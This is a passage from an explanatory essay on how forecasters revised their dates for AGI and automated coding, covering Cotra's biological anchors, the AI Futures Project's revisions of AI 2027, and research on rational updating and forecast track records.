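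Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was a much more detailed forecast of this kind. It forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains her method. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI by averaging several comparisons with biology, including the computing power of the brain and all the computation in the evolution of animal brains. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow, which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her median estimate for when effective compute would reach the required level was about 2050.

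By 2022 Cotra had moved her own date to 2040. A year later Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to her model, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 that both models still gave dates that were too late, mostly because their estimate of growth in effective compute was too low. Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold growth a year, while a review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient.

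According to Alexander, effective compute in the model had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold. That takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives growth of about 8.3-fold a year and a wait of 13 years, so that figure explains nearly all of the difference. The calculation is too simple to reproduce Cotra's median, but it roughly shows how sensitive the date was to the assumed growth rate.

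Cotra took her figure mainly from a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this to about 30% because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so on transformative AI, which nobody had built. On a logarithmic scale, roughly two-thirds of her error came from the paper's figure and one-third from her own adjustment. Alexander says the paper's figure was too low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already made the simple improvements.

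Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Even so, the model gave a probability below 10% to dates as early as today's typical forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought it was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

Alexander's account is more convincing about the 30% figure than about the 2050 date. Data from 2020 to 2025 contradict the 30% figure. But AGI has not arrived, so when he calls 2050 about twenty years too late, he is comparing it with other forecasters' current views. Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model gives 2030, which also matches current opinion but has not yet been tested.

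### Kokotajlo and Lifland up to *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has published a history of its two main forecasters' median forecasts. In the table, AGI means TED-AI and AC means Automated Coder. The AGI dates for April 2026 are calculated from the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
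| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | – | – |
| Winter of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| Turn of 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

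Kokotajlo made his largest revision years before *AI 2027*. His forecasts imply that his median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, rather than of AGI itself, so some of the twenty-year change may come from the different milestone. His median was 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and 2027 by that December.

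Lifland began with a much later date, a median of 2060 in 2021. He assumed that people who work on AI tend to expect it too soon. In July 2022 he moved to 2050, because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's scores on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 his median was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suspects that GPT-4 and Cotra's revision both played a part. He attributes his next move, to 2035, at least partly to spending time with people who had earlier dates. He then moved to 2032 because of early results from his own model and higher AI scores than he had expected on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

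On AXRP, Lifland explained why Kokotajlo chose 2027. In 2024 Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers had done little training for those. He also thought that, if trends continued, every benchmark he knew of would reach its ceiling by about 2027. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic argued that gaps would remain once AI had mastered the benchmarks.

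The AI 2027 scenario kept its original date because moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

### Why many people moved later in 2025

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, explains why the mood changed during 2025 in a transcript from 80,000 Hours (2026). OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had caused great excitement around the start of the year. OpenAI had trained them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Many people hoped the skills would carry over to messier work, as had happened with earlier training to follow instructions. But the models remained poor at jobs such as booking a flight or organizing an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that he had moved his dates later because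 such a transfer of skills had been one plausible route to very fast progress.

It also became clear that much of the improvement came from giving models more time to think. Wiblin puts this share at more than two-thirds. Developers could increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to give models ten or a hundred minutes on ordinary questions. Reinforcement learning also seemed hard to scale up, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might be a millionth as efficient as training a model to predict text.

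Other doubts were older. AI systems didn't learn on the job the way a new employee does, and they had changed most workplaces much less than their demonstrations suggested. AI research also involves more than writing code, so making code easier to produce might only move the bottleneck elsewhere. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had led Tesla's work on self-driving software, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the bottleneck for coding agents was "Actually making it work", as quoted on Longterm Wiki.

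People moved their dates later even though, as Wiblin notes, Epoch AI's capability index had been rising faster since April 2024. They thought they had found the causes of the recent gains and expected those causes to run out. Wiblin wasn't sure they were right, because AI companies had so far always found something new to scale up when an older method began to give smaller returns.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved to later dates during the same months. In July Lifland cited corrections to his model and "downlift", evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In August Kokotajlo moved his date to the end of 2029 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher he largely agreed with. By November he was saying "around 2030", because events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

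### The five-year change in the model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's inputs at their median values, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to AC but somewhat harder, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Effect on the date |
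|---|---|
| New input values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments added as a limit | 1 year later |

Only about seven months of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected. Most of the rest came from changes in how it modeled AI research.

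One of those changes corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the output of software researchers, software would improve twice as fast forever. The group hadn't realized that this assumes a φ of exactly 1 in Jones's research equation. The old model also overestimated the speedup from AI in the years before a superhuman coder, partly because of a programming bug.

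Lifland's own date moved less than the model's because he had already allowed for mistakes he hadn't found. In April 2025 the old model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he gave 2030. At the end of the year he put AC at mid-2032, again later than his model did.

The newspapers that mistook the new model for a retreat from a 2027 median also presented the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, when it came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo had already moved his date most of the way to the end of 2030 before the model came out. The group admits that it had not displayed its old medians or the year it now considers most likely very prominently. It has since changed the website to use Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

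Kokotajlo was uneasy about the new date. Coding agents had improved so much in one year that he felt strongly AC was no more than five years away, but he decided that the model was probably right and his intuition wrong. He also wrote that private information made him expect to move the date earlier in his next revision.

### The winter of the coding agents

Wiblin recorded his explanation of the later dates on January 29, 2026. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI research were fully automated in 2027, but found it plausible from around 2029 or 2030. Within weeks he added an update explaining why forecasters were moving their dates earlier again.

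Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in early February. Both were much better at coding and at long, multi-step tasks, and both companies said the models had helped build themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had already become popular over the holidays. A Google engineer reported that it took Claude Code an hour to produce a prototype of a system whose design her team had been exploring for a year.

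Wiblin also revised two of his technical arguments. Epoch AI had pointed out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, so heavy use of thinking time soon becomes affordable. Other researchers told him that reinforcement learning did more than make models reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however long they could think, while newer ones could often do tasks that take people hours. A later 80,000 Hours episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that thinking time mattered less than people had believed.

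Still, Wiblin suspected that opinion was overshooting, as it had probably done in the other direction in October. He did not think anyone knew whether the technology was improving faster. Coding agents might have become good enough for ordinary use, and people adopt a tool quickly once that happens, even if it is improving at a steady rate. That would be a reason to expect large economic effects sooner, but a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner.

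Cotra, who had since joined METR, changed her view for a more specific reason. She had published forecasts for 2026 on January 14, and in early March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative". A written forecast with a deadline is better evidence of surprise than a feeling that AI has become impressive, because the forecaster can't later adjust what they expected.

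Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another revision, which followed several better-than-expected models and demonstrations of very large coding projects. It forecasts a 50% time horizon of years or even decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast is hours or days. Someone who works mainly on easy-to-check tasks may therefore see AI improve far more than someone whose work is harder to check.

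### What changed in April 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project attributes the change to METR's new set of tasks, results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and two changes to Kokotajlo's estimates. He cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon required for AC from three working years to one.

The formula for a constant doubling time gives a rough value for each change. The table starts with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and assumes that its 80% horizon was about 32 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

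| Inputs | Date for AC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 5.5-month doubling, three-year threshold | January 2032 | – |
| Replace Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, at 1.2 hours | September 2031 | 4 months earlier |
| Cut the doubling time to 4 months | March 2030 | 18 months earlier |
| Cut the threshold to one year | September 2029 | 6 months earlier |

Making the changes in a different order would alter the split somewhat, but the doubling time would still matter most.

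Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about 18 months, not 28, because his model is superexponential. The last doublings on such a curve take little time, so removing them by lowering the threshold shortens the wait by less. Reducing the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 still matters a great deal, because it cuts each doubling by 27%, and 27% of the wait from April 2026 to late 2029 is about a year.

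The group reports no change in Lifland's threshold, but he cut his doubling time to 4.5 months and his AC median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An 18% cut in a wait of nearly six years brings the date forward by about 13 months, which accounts for most of the change. So a large revision didn't require a lower threshold like Kokotajlo's.

Only some of this was new evidence. The result for Opus 4.6 clearly was, although METR's measurements are imprecise enough that the four months could easily be two or eight. Kokotajlo lowered the threshold on his own judgment, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The change in doubling time involved both evidence and judgment. He had already noticed in December that horizons seemed to be doubling about every four months, but he thought this came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning and would probably slow within a year or two. By April, METR's new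 tasks had shown a faster trend and the latest models had stayed on it, which mainly persuaded him to trust a figure he already knew.

He had also said in December that he would move his forecast earlier if benchmark trends kept their pace or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. Because he had named these tests in advance, his revision is harder to dismiss as a reaction to general excitement.

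The group gave a little weight to AI company researchers who still expected automated AI research sooner than it did. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is slight evidence for it.

### Smaller changes in August

By August, Kokotajlo had moved his AC median to November 2027 and Lifland had moved his to January 2030, both shifts of roughly half a year. Their colleague Brendan Halstead published his first forecast, January 2029. Lifland and colleagues called the changes slight and put more emphasis on their new uplift and revenue methods.

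Kokotajlo largely accepted the model's forecast, but moved it one month earlier after comparing the predictions in *AI 2027* with actual events. The group estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and that AC would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace stayed at 75%. In April it had estimated the pace at about 65%, but the two estimates aren't fully comparable because the group had dropped some older predictions from the comparison.

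Lifland's date remained later than Kokotajlo's because he still allowed for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The two forecasters disagree much more about how late AC might arrive than about how early. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of AC by January 2027 and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027, five months later. Their dates for a 90% chance were more than 40 years apart, at April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland.

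*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that in November, after METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic, all its authors came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

### Kinds of reasons

The reasons behind these revisions differ in how much they should influence other forecasters.

| Reason | Example | What other forecasters can learn |
|---|---|---|
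| New data | Lifland's move to 2050 after surprising test scores | They should usually move too, if they had expected similar results |
| A corrected model | The AI Futures Project's allowance for diminishing returns | They should move only if they relied on the old model or made the same mistake |
| A moved threshold | Kokotajlo's cut from three working years to one | Nothing about the speed of progress, but perhaps something about what the milestone requires |
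| Experience of a new system | Kokotajlo's reaction to Opus 4.6 | The system may have abilities that benchmarks miss, but an impression is hard to check |
| Other people's opinions | Lifland's move to 2035 in mid-2024 | Little, unless those people had evidence of their own |

Forecasters sometimes change their dates partly because of one another's views. Lifland moved his dates earlier partly because of Cotra, and in August Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. When several members of this small community revise their dates in the same month, they may be responding to one piece of evidence and to one another, so treating each revision as independent could count the same opinion twice.

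A single event can also give a forecaster several reasons to change a date. Opus 4.6 gave Kokotajlo a new data point, more confidence in a short doubling time and a reason to lower his threshold. If the model's score on METR's tasks overstated its usefulness, or if its coding skill made it seem more generally capable than it was, more than one of his inputs would be wrong in the same direction.

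## Does a run of earlier dates mean the forecasters were making a mistake?

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median date for AGI earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. This run doesn't by itself show that he was making a mistake, because a rational forecaster can make many revisions in the same direction. A forecaster's date is too late if the average of all possible revisions would bring it forward, but not merely because the next revision will probably do so.

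### The rule against predictable revision

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and is about to see test results for a new model. She thinks the results are equally likely to be good or bad. Good results would raise her probability to 60%, and bad ones would lower it to 20%. The average of the two is 40%, her current probability.

This has to be true of any consistent forecaster. AGI can arrive by 2035 after good results or after bad ones, so

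P(AGI) = P(good) × P(AGI if good) + P(bad) × P(AGI if bad)

The left side is her probability today. The right side is the average of the probabilities she will hold after seeing the results, weighted by how likely each result is. If that average were 50%, she would be contradicting herself, and should either move to 50% now or rethink how she would react to the results. Expected (mean) dates follow the same rule, because her mean date today is the weighted average of her mean dates after good and bad results.

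A forecaster may still know which way her estimate will probably move. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person has a 99% chance of becoming one point more confident and a 1% chance of becoming 99 points less confident, so the average change is zero.

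The rule also limits how likely a forecaster should think a large revision is. As Carlsmith notes, nobody should see more than a one in ten chance that their probability will rise tenfold, or more than an even chance that it will double. This limits changes in median dates too, because a forecaster's median reaches 2030 only when their probability of AGI by 2030 reaches 50%. According to Hadshar, Cotra's 2020 model gave about an 8% chance that developers could obtain enough computing power for transformative AI by 2030. Anyone who used 8% as their probability of AGI by 2030 should have seen at most a 16% chance of moving their median to 2030 or earlier. If they have since moved it that far, they either saw evidence they had thought unlikely or should have given a higher probability in 2020.

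Medians don't have to follow the rule. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 2030, 2034 and 2062. Her median is 2034 and her mean is 2042. If she is about to learn the true date, her median will move to that date. On average it will move to 2042, eight years later than her current median. Published medians usually come from forecasts with a long tail of late dates like this one, so they may well drift later on average even if the forecaster makes no mistake.

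Kokotajlo came close to breaking the rule in December 2025, when he published a date for an Automated Coder while expecting to move it earlier at his next revision. He had based the date largely on a model that didn't include his private information, so the date probably wasn't quite what he believed.

### Why a run can be innocent

Suppose that each year a forecaster has an 80% chance of moving her expected date one year earlier and a 20% chance of moving it four years later. The average revision is zero:

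0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0

She obeys the rule, yet she has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of moving her date earlier four times in a row, and an 11% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Her revisions could look like this if AI usually keeps improving but may run into a serious obstacle in any given year. Each year without the obstacle makes her date a little earlier, and the obstacle would make it much later.

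*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives an example from politics. A candidate will win if he avoids a gaffe until the election, and he has an even chance of making one each week. With three weeks left, he has a 12.5% chance of winning. If he makes no gaffe, an observer should raise that estimate each week, to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. The observer revises upwards three times in a row without having made a mistake.

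Augenblick and Rabin also prove that a rational forecaster's expected value can be likely to follow any sequence of revisions, provided that a rare, extreme outcome balances it. A list of expected dates therefore can't prove that the forecaster made a mistake. A critic would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was at each step.

Forecasters share much of their evidence, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten forecasters each had a 41% chance of moving their date earlier four times, and their revisions were independent, the chance that all ten would do so is about 1 in 7,500. If they all react to the same evidence in the same way, the chance is still 41%.

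The passage of time makes a run of earlier dates more surprising. If AGI had a probability q of arriving this year and didn't arrive, the mean date should move later by

q ÷ (1 − q) × (mean date − this year)

A forecaster's average revision is zero only if it includes the possibility that AGI arrives. In years when AGI doesn't arrive, the forecaster's mean date should move slightly later on average. This delay is about seven months for a forecaster who gave this year a 2% chance and whose mean is 30 years away, and about eleven months for one who gave it a 10% chance and whose mean is eight years away. A forecaster whose date keeps moving earlier must therefore be getting enough evidence for earlier AGI each year to outweigh this delay, or be making a mistake.

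### Slow reactions in other fields

Economists can use large collections of past forecasts to test whether forecasters react fully to news. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available at the time. Past revisions to an efficient forecast should not help predict the next one. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones in 50 of 51 cases.

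If forecasters react too slowly, a single event can cause a run of earlier dates. Suppose some news justifies moving a date eight years earlier, but the forecaster makes only half of the remaining correction each year. She moves her date four years earlier, then two, then one, even though nothing new has happened.

Lifland's AGI dates are too few for a convincing test. He made eight clear moves between 2021 and April 2026, and in five of the seven consecutive pairs, both moves were in the same direction. If each direction were equally likely every time, the chance of at least five matching pairs would be 23%. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) suggests combining forecasts of many events when records are short. That is harder with AGI, which is only one event.

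An average can also lag behind the news when nobody in the group is being irrational. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko studied professional forecasts of US inflation. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, actual inflation was typically about 1.2 points above the new forecast, so forecasters as a group had moved a little less than halfway to the actual figure. The paper shows that this can happen if people receive different, imperfect information, or if they update only occasionally. A slow drift in Metaculus' median or in a survey of researchers could have the same cause, so it is weaker evidence of a mistake than a run of earlier dates from one person.

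Individuals sometimes make the opposite mistake and revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin measure how much people change their minds by squaring each change in probability and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster who eventually learns the answer, the total should on average equal p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability. In data from over 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, probabilities moved about 20% more by this measure than they should have.

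*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may explain why both mistakes occur. It found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AGI forecasters are similar, they will make too much of an ordinary model release and too little of a real change in the pace of progress. The first mistake would tend to cause reversals, and the second would cause runs.

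Carlsmith describes a further mistake, which he noticed in himself. A person may accept that the next AI models will be much better, but be shaken when they arrive. In his example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is, but raises that estimate to 50% after using the model. Forecasters could make the same mistake with dates. If they expected this year's models to be as good as they are, seeing them shouldn't change their forecasts much. However, a first-hand impression isn't always the better guide. Someone afraid of flying will think a crash more likely once on board, and has no reason to adopt that estimate in advance.

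### Underestimating exponential growth

People are also bad at extending exponential growth in their heads. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an exponentially growing series of numbers and asked them to predict a later value. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), by the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, found the same tendency in personal finance. The more a household underestimated compound growth, the more it tended to borrow and the less it tended to save.

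This mistake can produce a long run of earlier dates. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, so it reaches 1,000 at about year 10. Each year, a forecaster assumes that the latest annual increase will stay the same.

| Year of forecast | Quantity | Latest increase | Forecast year for reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 65.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 35.3 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | 20.6 |
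| 8 | 256 | 128 | 13.8 |
| 9 | 512 | 256 | 10.9 |

If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, a forecaster who assumes it will keep growing by last year's amount will move the date earlier each year. People who extend METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale avoid this mistake, but someone who judges by how much AI improved last year may make it.

The International Energy Agency also raised its outlook for solar power repeatedly. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The agency's figure implied growth of about 12% a year, and actual growth was about 40%. Its outlooks over the following years were higher, but they still projected that annual installations would stay roughly level. In its defense, the agency presented its main scenario as the result of existing policies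 rather than as a forecast, and governments did introduce new policies. Still, after several upward revisions, anyone using the scenario as a forecast should have allowed for faster growth.

### How short-term AI forecasts turned out

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included many questions with early deadlines. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Four of those 38 were about AI performance, and the table shows the probability each group gave to each outcome that occurred.

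| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Their four misses aren't independent, because better language models helped with every one of these tests.

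The same tournament is evidence against a general habit of underestimating technology. Its forecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. If the forecasters had simply failed to grasp exponential growth, they should have been too pessimistic about these technologies as well.

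Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the existing trend. The group's median was considerably more accurate than individual forecasters, but still didn't beat the formula. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suited simple formulas.

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the answers of 421 people, recruited largely through a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

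| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

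The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest mistake was about revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year, while many of them had assumed it would double or triple. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Older results are mixed too. A study published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones that AI researchers had forecast in 2016 and concluded that the forecasts were "just right" overall. Even so, the researchers' date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so they made a large revision to the final date despite being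 about right on individual milestones.

### Todd's two mistakes

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his and others' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. In August 2025, Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, where he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

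Todd's other forecasts held up better. Most panelists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it had done so by April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still seemed on track in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's revenue forecast may turn out too high, although it covered more companies. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

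AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated it.

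The October scoring makes forecasters look somewhat too cautious. A forecast of $90 billion by December is proved too low if revenue passes that in July, but a forecast that is far too high can't be proved wrong until December. This doesn't explain the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, which were large and came a year early.

Todd blames two mistakes. The first was averaging two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new. On Epoch AI's capability index, the old pace was about 7 points a year and the new one about 14. Over 18 months, the average gives about 16 points and the faster pace about 21. The five-point gap equals roughly four months of progress at the faster pace.

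This was probably not a mistake in reasoning. If the two trends were equally likely, the average was the right expected value. A forecaster who used it would move their date earlier if the fast trend continued and later if it ended, as the rule requires. Using the average was a mistake only if Todd had good reason at the time to think the faster trend was more likely.

Todd's second mistake was that he hadn't fully appreciated that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years, but someone who adds two points every six months predicts 10%. The doubling has to slow as the score approaches 100%, so this reasoning is useful mainly for low scores. His mistake is a clear case of underestimating exponential growth, and a forecaster who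 keeps making it will keep revising in the same direction. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

### Grading *AI 2027*

While most forecasters were too cautious, *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also created the scenario, compares it with actual events. For each numerical prediction, the paper calculates the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If progress that took nine months in the scenario takes twelve in reality, the pace is 75%.

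They put the overall pace at about 65%. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. Averaging all fifteen directly gives 75%.

The scenario's SWE-bench Verified score for mid-2025 was 85%, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. The group had also published a time-horizon graph that contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace on a corrected version, so the same METR data can make the scenario seem far too fast or almost exactly right.

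*AI 2027* places the period between fully automated coding and superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely, because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. At the faster pace that Lifland and colleagues estimated in August, those dates would be somewhat earlier. Revenue has since moved well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that *AI 2027* projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

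A pace below 100% is not very surprising, because the group's own median forecasts were later than the scenario. The group also chose the measures and graded its own work. But it wrote down specific numbers in advance, so its mistakes are much easier to check than those of most AGI forecasters.

### Forecasts that came too early

Many famous predictions about AI have been far too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work people can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In July 2020 Elon Musk told the *New York Times* that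 AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. By July 2025 the best models succeeded in half their attempts at software tasks that take people about two hours.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions were very similar to those of non-experts and to earlier predictions that had already failed. If people in every decade say that AGI is twenty years away, the predicted date moves one year later every year. So over most of the field's history, forecasts predictably moved towards later dates.

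AI company leaders have recently made better forecasts than this record suggests. Todd finds that they were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

The record of failed AGI dates is also one-sided, because until AGI arrives, only dates that were too early can fail. Anyone who predicted AGI by 1985 was wrong, but someone who predicted in 1967 that it would arrive in 2200 can't be proved wrong until AGI arrives early or 2200 passes without it. The failures so far show that confident early dates deserve suspicion, but they don't show that today's later dates are more accurate.

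### From benchmark errors to AGI dates

Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks should probably expect AGI sooner, but how much sooner depends on why they thought it was far away. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 20 years only because she thinks AI is improving slowly. If it turns out to be improving twice as fast as she thought, she should cut her estimate to 10 years. Another forecaster also says 20 years, but he expects AI to take 5 years to master the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks and another 15 to gain abilities that benchmarks don't measure. If progress on benchmarks turns out to be twice as fast as he thought, he should cut his estimate only to 17.5 years.

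Epoch AI describes this kind of disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial part of their disagreement is how much benchmark progress matters for AGI. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than other respondents, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's AGI dates.

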